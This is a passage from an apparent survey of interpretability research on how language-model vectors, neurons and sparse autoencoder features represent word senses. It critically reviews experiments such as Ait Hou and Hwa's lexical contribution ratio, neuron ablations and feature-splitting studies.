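The methods also rank differently here than on test lists. Clustering by affinity propagation was the weakest approach in Periti and Tahmasebi's comparison, yet on the forum it found eight real changes where PRT found three. Fifteen words are too few to prefer clustering on this basis, and the two studies measured the shift between clusters differently. Still, a method's score for ranking test words evidently does not reliably predict how many false positives it will produce. The annotators read only lists produced with BERT, so it is unknown how many of XL-LEXEME's highest-scoring words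 would be real changes.

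## Experiments that vary wording and meaning separately

In ordinary text, a word's sense and the topic of the sentence usually change together, so a difference between two vectors could come from either, however many sentences researchers collect. Researchers therefore build comparisons in which only one of the two changes. They can keep a word's meaning fixed and change its surroundings, so any change in the vector is contextual variance. They can also compare uses of one word in different senses with uses of different words that have the same meaning.

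These experiments show that a word's vectors change even when its meaning stays the same, and that the vectors for one word used in two different senses are more similar than the vectors for two synonyms. Some of the experiments also alter a model's activations to test whether it uses sense information. Their results give some support to the claim that it does, but none of them changes the sense information alone.

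### The same meaning in different surroundings

BERT was trained partly to judge whether two sentences were adjacent in a text. To mark which sentence a token belongs to, BERT adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and another to every token of the second. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, show algebraically that some of this marker survives to the last layer, because each layer adds its output to its input. A word's vector may therefore depend on whether its sentence came first or second, which is unrelated to the word's meaning.

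They gave the larger BERT consecutive pairs of sentences from a collection of books and split each word's vectors by sentence position. The vectors were closer to the average for their own position than to the average for the other, with a standardised difference of 0.53. But this comparison could hardly have come out otherwise. The average of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to them, and for any other point r,

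mean squared distance to r = mean squared distance to the average + |r − average|².

If a word's usages were split at random into two halves, each half would also fit its own average better than the other half's. This advantage would be largest for rare words, whose averages are noisiest, and Mickus and colleagues did find smaller differences for frequent words. Without a comparison to random halves, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from sentence position.

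Their test on sentence similarity is better evidence. They summed the vectors of each sentence and measured how well the cosine between two sums correlated with human ratings of how related the sentences were. The correlations on two benchmarks were 0.48 and 0.59 when BERT received the sentences separately, but 0.36 and 0.37 when it received them together. Part of the drop may come from attention, since tokens in sentences entered together can draw information from both. Whatever the cause, the input format changed the similarities although the sentences were the same. Giving BERT one sentence at a time avoids the problem.

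Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, used paraphrases to keep the meaning fixed. They took these from a database of English phrases that share a translation in another language, with automatic alignments showing which words correspond. They sampled 2,500 word pairs from each of four groups, based on whether the two words were the same and whether they were aligned.

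In BERT's last layer, aligned uses of the same word had the highest similarities, so paraphrasing usually changes a word's vector little. There were clear exceptions, such as "action", whose vectors in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation" had a cosine of only 0.28. Across 2,181 aligned pairs, similarity fell as the word's position changed more (rank correlation −0.29). Grammar may explain some of this, because "action" follows a preposition in the first phrase and modifies "plan" in the second. The vectors for commas changed even more; the one in "it is important, however," had a cosine of 0.08 with the one in "however, it should be".

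The number of senses a word has in WordNet made little difference to how stable its vector was. This helps explain why Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that the vectors of ambiguous words vary more than those of unambiguous ones, even when every sentence uses the same sense. If that extra variation mostly disappears when the surrounding phrase also keeps its meaning, the most likely cause is that ambiguous words appear in more varied contexts. However, the paraphrases are short and share many words, so they may not vary enough to reveal a difference.

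The results were weaker for synonyms, because the similarities of aligned but different words overlapped heavily with those of words that did not correspond at all. Even among single-word paraphrases that people gave the top rating, "garbage" and "trash" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while "fervor" and "enthusiasm" had a similarity of 0.52. A shared meaning is evidently not enough to make two vectors similar. Testing whether a shared word has more effect also requires pairs that use the same word in different senses. Burdick and colleagues had few of these, because 90 per cent of their unaligned uses of the same word were function words such as "the" and "of".

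### Shared word against shared meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, made this comparison with neurons. In each transformer layer, the network that follows attention first expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2), each of which is the activation of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in the same neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that some cases have a simpler cause. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may just respond to the word "bank".

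They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions, illustrated here with "plant".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" (factory), twice | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (living thing) |
| Different words | "plant" and "works" (both factory) | "plant" and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor and covered 407 nouns and verbs. Each word had two senses that are far apart in WordNet, with 5 to 15 sentences for each sense. Only 251 of the words had a synonym that occurs often enough in SemCor. The nine models were released between 2018 and 2023 and ranged in size from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion).

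In every model, average cosine similarity was highest for pairs that shared both word and meaning, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the meaning, and pairs that shared neither. The order was the same when Ait Hou and Hwa counted which neurons were active instead of using cosine. This order also fits the result for synonyms in the paraphrase study.

To express how much more a shared word matters than a shared meaning, they define a lexical contribution ratio. Let B be the average similarity of pairs that share both, W of pairs that share only the word, M of pairs that share only the meaning, and N of pairs that share neither. Then

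R = (W − M) / (B − N).

In LLaMA-2-70B, W was 0.117, M was 0.076 and R was 0.45, averaged over layers. The numerator of R is 0.041, so the full range from N to B must be about 0.041 / 0.45 = 0.091.

It would be easy to read 0.45 as the share of the overlap that comes from the word, but that share is larger. Suppose that sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, whatever else the pair shares. Then W = N + w, M = N + m and B = N + w + m, which gives

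R = (w − m) / (w + m).

For LLaMA-2-70B, w is about 0.066 and m about 0.025, so the word accounts for 73 per cent of the range. A ratio of zero would mean that word and meaning contribute equally.

In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, though not steadily. The word's share, by the same formula, fell from about 87 to 65 per cent. We would expect this fall if each layer adds context to a vector that starts out identifying only the word. BERT's ratio was lower than GPT-2's in every layer and reached 0.21. One likely reason is that GPT-2 cannot use clues that come after the word, which raises W.

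The percentages depend on the assumption that the two contributions add together. Ait Hou and Hwa report that departures from additivity were smaller than 0.04 in all models, and take that as support for the assumption. But 0.04 is almost half of LLaMA-2-70B's full range. With a departure that large, the word contribution could be anywhere from about twice to nine times the meaning contribution. The order of the four conditions does not depend on the assumption.

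A later study, *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that addition may fail in deeper layers. The researchers split the vectors of words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, into three parts: an average for the word, an average for the grammatical class, and an interaction, meaning whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. In six models, the interaction was almost absent in the input vectors but made up 10 to 25 per cent of the three parts combined by the last layer. They did not test dictionary senses, but a similar interaction between word and sense would make R harder to interpret in the layers where R is lowest. They also estimated that the context of the individual usage accounted for 56 to 72 per cent of all the variance in these vectors, the word for 19 to 38 per cent, and its grammatical class for 1 to 3 per cent.

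Ait Hou and Hwa's design separates the word from its meaning, but not meaning from topic. Two sentences about factories probably both mention workers or machines. The contribution credited to meaning therefore includes topic, and sense alone may contribute less than 0.025.

They repeated the comparison with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, and a shared word again produced more overlap than a shared meaning. GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57, which they describe as closely matching the SemCor results. The ratio fell in both datasets, but its final value was about twice as high for the Wikipedia sentences, so its size depends heavily on the words and texts chosen.

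### Whether the overlap comes from the input

All uses of a word start from nearly the same input vector, so some overlap between them is unavoidable. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the input doesn't account for all of the overlap, and they test this by checking whether R is higher in the neurons than in the input vectors.

| Model | Input vectors | First layer | Lowest value in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
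| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA (a relative of BERT) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The left-to-right models pass this test in the first layer, mostly by a small margin. GPT-2 already fails it in the second layer, where R is 0.63. BERT and ELECTRA fail it in every layer. The figures better fit the simpler account, in which the overlap starts in the shared input vector and context gradually dilutes it. The overlap would still matter on that account, since it remains in the last layer.

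The overlap seems to lie in a small number of directions. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activations of synonyms from those of 62 words and found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 such directions in GPT-2 reduced the gap between W and M from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. However, because these directions came from differences between words and their synonyms, removing them was likely to bring synonyms closer together. The paper also reports that W rose and M fell, which would widen the gap, so its figures are consistent only if W fell and M rose.

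### Neurons that distinguish senses

A shared word could dominate the overall similarity even if some neurons responded strongly to sense. To look for such neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa took the difference between a neuron's average activations for a word's two senses and divided it by the standard deviation within each sense. They called neurons sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In the four smaller models, under 1 per cent of the neurons in any layer were sense-selective, or at most about 27 of 3,072 in GPT-2.

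Chance may account for some of these selective neurons. If activations follow a bell curve, a neuron whose activation is unrelated to sense will pass the threshold about 0.03 per cent of the time with ten sentences per sense, but 1.3 per cent with five. For the words with the fewest sentences, chance alone could produce as many selective neurons as Ait Hou and Hwa found on average.

A model can hold a lot of information about sense even if few of its neurons are selective, because many weak differences can add up. Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes on groups of neurons of equal size. Probes on sense-selective neurons identified the sense 91 per cent of the time, those on random neurons 69 per cent and those on sense-blind neurons 42 per cent. All three kinds of probe identified the word around 85 per cent of the time.

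The gap between 91 and 42 per cent is probably too large, because Ait Hou and Hwa appear to have chosen the neurons using the same labelled sentences on which they then tested the probes. The 42 per cent looks like a symptom of this, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Suppose a neuron has the same average activation for both senses across all the sentences. Holding out one sentence shifts the average for its sense away from it. The sentence is then closer to the other sense's average, so the probe tends to get it wrong.

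Their test on the 20 Wikipedia nouns, which have far more sentences, gave more moderate results. A classifier using GPT-2's more selective neurons was right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent using all neurons and 83.6 per cent using the "sense-blind" ones. Always choosing the most frequent sense would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Neurons that seem sense-blind individually can evidently identify a sense quite well together, which supports the readout claim but makes "sense-blind" a misleading name.

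Ait Hou and Hwa also searched, without using sense labels, for form detectors, which are neurons that respond consistently to one word. Of these, 67 per cent were sense-blind and 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. With ten sentences per sense, about 72 per cent of neurons unaffected by sense would score below 0.5, so most of the form detectors probably respond to the word itself.

### Removing neurons

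Ait Hou and Hwa tested the use claim by ablation, which means disabling part of a model and measuring the effect. They replaced each chosen neuron's activation at the ambiguous word with that neuron's average, in all layers at once. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the actual text a lower probability. The table shows the results for GPT-2 on 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

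| Neurons removed | Change for sentences with sense A | Change for sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for sense B hurt predictions in sentences with sense B and hardly affected the others, as the use claim predicts. The result for sense A is much weaker. Removing its neurons raised perplexity by 0.55, but removing random neurons changed it by more, lowering it by 0.64. Ait Hou and Hwa report that, averaged over the two senses, the effects of selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific to one sense as those of blind neurons. For sense A alone, the figure would be 2.8.

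They also tested the claim more directly by checking, on held-out sentences, whether GPT-2 gave a higher probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" or "river" for "bank". It did so 73 per cent of the time. Removing sense-selective neurons lowered this figure by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons. GPT-2 therefore seems to use the sense-selective neurons when it predicts words that depend on the sense, though these neurons may also carry information about the topic.

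The difference between the groups shrinks in larger models. Removing sense-selective neurons changed the output distribution three to five times as much as removing the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion. Targeting these neurons also did little to improve model editing. When Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to alter a particular prediction, limiting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised a score for preserving the other sense from 0.519 to 0.540.

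### Features that respond to both senses

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find units that are easier to interpret than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Ait Hou and Hwa found that, depending on the model and layer, 18 to 36 per cent of the features active for an ambiguous word did not separate its senses. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with 128,000 features did about as badly as one with 32,000.

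A feature that responds equally to both senses of "bank" may not represent the word form, because a feature for plural nouns or for the start of a sentence should also respond equally to both. Researchers who conclude that such a feature represents the form "bank" would also have to check that it is active for "bank" and inactive for most other words.

Their own example fails this check. Feature 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2 responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". It was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that is active for hundreds of words cannot identify any one of them. A feature that was active on about half of all inputs, whatever the word, would pass their test for sense-blindness with many words. They have better grounds for rejecting the feature's automatic label,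 "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that frequently active features are common in another model and can track properties such as position or part of speech.

Ait Hou and Hwa also estimate how much word form inflates standard measures of polysemanticity. When a neuron flagged as polysemantic was active for two inputs, the inputs shared a word about 57 per cent of the time. This figure comes from a dataset built around repeated ambiguous words, and they say it is not a general rate. After they corrected the scores of neurons that respond to a word's form, only 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 were no longer flagged, and 10.4 per cent on average over all layers. They call this a lower bound because they corrected only the 50 strongest form detectors for each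 word. Still, reductions this small only weakly support the conclusion that a substantial portion of measured polysemanticity is really due to word identity.

### Following the clue through the model

Sentences that differ in a single word allow tighter control of the context. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used Trott and Bergen's sentence pairs, which contrast phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer, that connect "lamb" to the word before it. They used models from the Pythia family, whose developers also released versions saved during training.

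In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, two heads in layer 3 began to attend to the clue at about the point in training when distances between the vectors began to match human ratings of relatedness. Disabling these heads reduced the match clearly more than disabling other heads in the same layer. But what one of them attended to depended mostly on word position. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to "of" instead of "friendly".

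A model with 410 million parameters had heads that found the clue even when it was further away or a different part of speech. Disabling six of them had a very small effect on average and no effect in the model's best layer, probably because other heads do the same thing. This model's distances explained 52 per cent of the variance in the human ratings, compared with 15 per cent for the smallest model. The experiment shows how some contextual information reaches the vector of "lamb", but it does not test the use claim, because Rivière and Trott measured distances between vectors rather than the model's predictions.

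Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured predictions in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They took a word's vector from one sentence, such as "The steep bank holds the water", and inserted it at the same position in another, such as "The local bank holds my money". They then counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the vector came from. When the word's two meanings were unrelated, the overlap was 23 to 34 per cent for swaps in early layers, 66 to 79 per cent in middle layers and about 95 per cent in late layers.

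The result for late layers was almost inevitable, because a transformer computes its next-word prediction from the final vector at that position. The result for middle layers is more informative, because the model still had many layers in which to use the surrounding sentence, yet its predictions mostly followed the inserted vector. But the swap transfers all the information in the vector, including topic and grammar. Many of the pairs also differ in part of speech, as with "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb, which would change the predictions even in a model that ignored sense.

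Scott and colleagues found that the two vectors of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions kept diverging. Vectors with a low cosine distance in a late layer may therefore still differ in ways that affect the output. This agrees with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on predictions. Scott and colleagues did not correct for such coordinates, so part of the apparent convergence may come from them.

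As a control, they compared the vectors of words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where the word's position and grammatical role change but its sense does not. In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for ambiguous words used with unrelated meanings, so a change of role moved a vector about 40 per cent as far as a change of meaning did. The remaining difference is an upper limit on the effect of sense, because the sentences for an ambiguous word usually differ in topic as well, while the two "cat" sentences contain the same words. Some of the distance comparisons instead understate the effect of sense. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the clue comes after "pen", too late to affect its vector.

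## When a cluster or feature may be read as a concept

Researchers who conclude that a model has some concept usually start by collecting usages that fall into one cluster, or that activate one neuron or feature most strongly. A person or another language model then reads a few of these usages and writes a label for what they have in common. Finally, the researchers take the label to name something the model has learned.

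Contextual variance can make this inference wrong at each step. Usages may group together because of grammar or text source, as the elevated 1960s sentences about "neutron" did. Usages in a group usually share several properties, so a reader who notices a common topic may miss a common sentence structure. A theme may also be frequent in the texts the researchers searched even if the model has not learned it. A label is therefore a hypothesis. It is well supported if it still fits when the texts and wordings change, and if changing the feature alters the model's predictions in the way the label implies.

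### Neurons with several triggers, words with several senses

Labelling would be easier if each neuron responded to one concept, but this seems to be rare in large language models. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates in small networks trained on artificial data.

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three features, A, B and C. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. When only B is active, the readings for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. When B and C are both active, the vector is (−1, 0), and the readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0, 1 and 1. When all three are active, the vector is (0, 0) and every reading is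 0. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's value changes with all three features, however unrelated they are.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the useful case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. It adds that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

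*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses "polysemantic" only for a model's activations and "polysemous" only for words. A neuron that responds to both chess and rainfall is polysemantic, although neither word is ambiguous. "Bank" is polysemous however a model stores its meanings. A neuron that is active for two of those meanings may respond to each meaning separately or just detect the word, and one can test this with other words. If it responds to the meanings, it should also respond to "lender" and "riverside", which it should not do if it only detects "bank".

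### A neuron that seemed to mean three things

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the texts. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and, for each sentence, took the final vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. They then sorted the sentences by the value of one coordinate, or neuron, of this vector and read the top ten.

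The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each collection of text. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and opened with a date, and those from novels showed characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who searched only one collection would have found a convincing label for the neuron that did not fit the other two.

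Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random ten. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the 25 neurons, 82 per cent of 33 randomly chosen directions and 14 per cent of 29 random sets. The top sentences therefore tend to have something in common, but about as often for an arbitrary direction as for a neuron. Across the four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

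Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy different regions of the vector space, so the sentences with the highest values along a direction come from a different region in each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences with the highest values are often neighbours and share a theme, even if that theme does not become more common along the direction. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction on average, and another found 1.6.

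Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 915 common words, the group checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. In any one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.6 per cent showed the same trend in all four collections. That is far more than the 0.06 per cent expected if trends in the collections were independent, but a trend in one collection still had only about a 6 per cent chance of holding in all four.

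These results come from an early model and from vectors for whole sentences. However, reading the strongest examples is still a common method, and it resembles how Giulianelli and colleagues labelled clusters by the five usages nearest each centre.

### What a good label leaves open

Sparse autoencoders have since become the standard tool for finding features. An autoencoder turns a vector x into a long list of feature activations f and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them:

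f = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ·S(f),

where S(f) grows with the number or strength of the active features. This objective favours any feature that helps to rebuild vectors cheaply, whether it corresponds to a meaning, a grammatical role or a text source.

A language model usually writes a feature's label, and researchers score the label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings. One likely reason is that even an untrained transformer gives different words different vectors, so a feature can respond to one word and receive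 an accurate label. A high average score therefore does not show that training produced the features.

Reading the examples that activate a feature also doesn't show whether it misses similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts with the same meaning as a feature's examples. Many features with a clear theme often failed to activate on the new texts, although human judges confirmed that these resembled the examples. The failures became more common as autoencoders grew, in all seven types tested. A feature labelled "financial institutions" may therefore activate on only some ways of mentioning one.

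### Autoencoders and ambiguous words

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether features separate the senses of a word. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. The two sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each usage of the word, they found the feature with the highest activation. Ideally, both sentences would have the same top feature when the meaning is the same, and different ones otherwise. The table shows the results for three publicly available autoencoders.

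| Model | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meanings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In Pythia and Gemma, the top feature was almost as likely to stay the same when the word's meaning changed as when it did not. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. An autoencoder with the same top feature for every usage would have an F1 score of 0.67, for much the same reason that a single cluster per word is a strong baseline. GPT-2's autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.73, and those for Pythia and Gemma scored about 0.60.

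Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2, by default using sentences from the same dataset. Accuracy rose from 60 per cent with about 6,000 features to 67 per cent with 49,000, then fell to 66 per cent with 98,000.

The test may understate what the features contain, because it uses only the strongest one. A word can activate dozens of features, and the strongest may reflect grammar or the word's form while a weaker one encodes the sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

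They also report that feature activations for two different senses were much further apart in cosine distance than the original vectors, and conclude that the autoencoder separates the meanings. But they compare only pairs with different meanings. Anisotropy keeps the original vectors close together, and sparse activations may be far apart even when the meaning is the same.

The top features were interpreted by computing which next words each one makes more likely. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, these words included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For "space" in a sentence about the gap between someone's teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The lists fit the two senses well.

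The lists for "ball" are less convincing. When the word meant a formal dance, the top feature favoured "oons", "istics", "oon" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues flag "oons" as the rest of "balloons", but they connect "park" with social gatherings. "Park" seems much more likely to complete "ballpark", as "istics" completes "ballistics". If so, the feature concerns the letters "ball" and not dancing, and its label came from already knowing what "ball" meant in the sentence.

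### Whether features are basic units

Even a feature with an accurate label might belong to just one of several equally good ways to divide the model's activations. The results in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) suggest that features do not form a unique and complete list of indivisible parts.

To test completeness, they moved features from a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 features into one with 768. The 657 features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder (with a cosine below 0.7 to all of them) tended to improve its reconstructions, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed something the larger one captured. One example is a feature for the phrase "make sure". Features with a close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder tended to make its reconstructions worse, because it then counted the same information twice.

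Researchers tested whether features are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a much larger one, which had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder expressed each direction as a sum of about four parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

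The sums explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature contains much that its parts do not. Being able to write a direction as a sum also does not show that the model computes with the parts.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain composite features. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. Since training penalises active features, a larger autoencoder may learn a "blue square" feature even if the model handles colour and shape separately. They conclude that no single autoencoder size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

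### Feature splitting compared with cluster splitting

A larger autoencoder often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Raising k in k-means seems to have a similar effect. With both methods, a number that the researcher sets affects how many concepts the model appears to have.

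Autoencoders most resemble k-means when the model represents something continuous. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature covered its own arc, and adding more slightly improved the training score. K-means also divides a cloud of points that has no gaps. In one simulation, a single continuous feature took up so many units that an autoencoder with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real models.

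The comparison between clusters and features fails in other ways. K-means puts each usage in exactly one cluster, so when usages differ in both grammar and sense, the clusters usually reflect whichever accounts for more variance. One usage can activate many features, so a feature for grammatical subjects and a feature for finance can both be active on "bank". *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) similarly found that the static embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. It described sparse coding, a forerunner of these autoencoders, as clustering with overlapping clusters.

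Increasing k in k-means only divides the same usages more finely, while a larger autoencoder can add information that a smaller one left out. It can also keep the smaller one's broad features, according to Peng, Kleinberg and Garg in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a close match in every larger one. The larger autoencoders had about as many broad features as the small ones, plus many more narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters only became smaller.

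Some broad features disappeared as the autoencoders grew and then came back. For example, a feature for the initial letter "a" became less accurate, then recovered in the largest autoencoder. Accuracy did not drop when the smaller autoencoders were allowed more active features per text, so a tight limit on active features may cause much of the splitting. In k-means, a broad group cannot return alongside its parts.

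One of their examples is an ambiguous word form. In the autoencoder with 4,096 features, a single feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest autoencoder had separate features for these, so the split matched real differences in meaning. A larger autoencoder did not help in this way in Ait Hou and Hwa's test of GPT-2, so the result may depend on the model or on the use of whole texts.

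Peng and colleagues see their results as support for atomic features, a fixed set of units from which the model builds its vectors. Persistence does not establish that features are atomic, because a composite such as "blue square" could also persist from one size to the next. Their findings are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues if many features are stable and some of these are composites.

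### Four uses of "bank"

An example in *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that one vector can encode many things at once. Liu and Han used independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which a model's activations are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve. Most tokens often have small values along these directions, while a few have large ones. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a paragraph with four uses of "bank" and listed the five strongest components for each use. The table shows four of the five in layer 8.

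| Text just before "bank" | Meaning to a reader | Labels of strong components |
|---|---|---|
| "Maya stopped at the" | financial | Financial; place or building; early in document; follows "the" |
| "sitting on the grassy" | river | Water; follows "on"; financial; place or building |
| "first a" | financial | Financial; follows "a"; place or building; water |
| "then a" | river | Place or building; follows "a"; financial; repetition |

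Each vector mixes components for word meaning, the local phrase and the wider discourse, such as the repetition of an earlier word. No component distinguishes one sense of "bank" from the other.

In the last use, a reader can tell that "bank" means a river bank from the words "of earth holding the river in place", but these come after "bank", so they can't affect GPT-2's vector for it. The text before it had just mentioned a bank with counters, accounts and vaults, and by layer 10 the vector shared components labelled "Department" and "Investment" with both financial uses. A test with sense labels would count this as an error, although the vector is reasonable given the earlier text.

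Liu and Han followed a layer 6 component labelled "financial" through a sentence about depositing a check. It was active on "bank", and also near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". It therefore seems to track the financial topic, so a high value on "bank" does not show that the model has recorded a sense of that word.

Liu and Han treat their labels as working hypotheses and test them with matched prompts. A component labelled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon in a video game, but only 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner, which rules out sentence structure as the explanation. A second expert tested 127 confident labels in this way and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. Many labels became narrower. "Scientific research, Citation", for example, became the full stop that ends a title in a scientific reference. The tests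 depend on the prompts that the expert thought of, so they could miss unexpected triggers.

### Concepts that no dictionary lists

A cluster that matches no dictionary sense may still be a real concept in the model. Kilgarriff holds that senses depend on a purpose, and for predicting text it may be useful to distinguish "phone" as a subject from "phone" as an object, or to register that a word follows "a".

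This is probably true of many groups but not all, so anyone who claims that the model has its own category should make predictions that could fail.

If the model has a category, that category should carry over to new text sources and wordings. A category for ringing devices as subjects, for example, should appear in both news and novels and include "doorbell" as well as "phone". Neuron 221 fails this test under any of its three labels. Peng and colleagues offer broader evidence that some features carry over. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, while principal components shared at most 15 per cent.

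Even a feature that carries over may not affect the model's predictions, so a researcher also has to test the effect of changing it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, interpreting features by how they relate to both the prompt and the output. It measures output by how likely the model is to produce a singular or a plural verb. If a feature represents that the subject is plural, strengthening it should make "are" more likely than "is" without changing the topic.

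Superposition makes such experiments harder to interpret. In the example with two neurons, suppose that A is active and a researcher adds B's direction. The vector becomes (0.5, 0.87), and A's reading unintentionally falls from 1 to 0.5. A change in the output could then come from the change in A. The researcher therefore needs to compare the effect with that of equally large changes in other directions, and to state in advance what should stay the same. The random removals in Ait Hou and Hwa's ablation experiment served as such a comparison.

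A category that passes both tests should count as one of the model's concepts, even if no dictionary has a word for it. The table lists the checks required for this claim and for narrower ones.

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| A word's usages form separate groups | Look for gaps between the groups, and compare the result with a single cluster |
| The groups are word senses | Use labelled usages in which topic and grammar do not reveal the sense |
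| A new group reflects a change in meaning | Compare random halves of one period, keeping each text whole, and look for the group in other sources |
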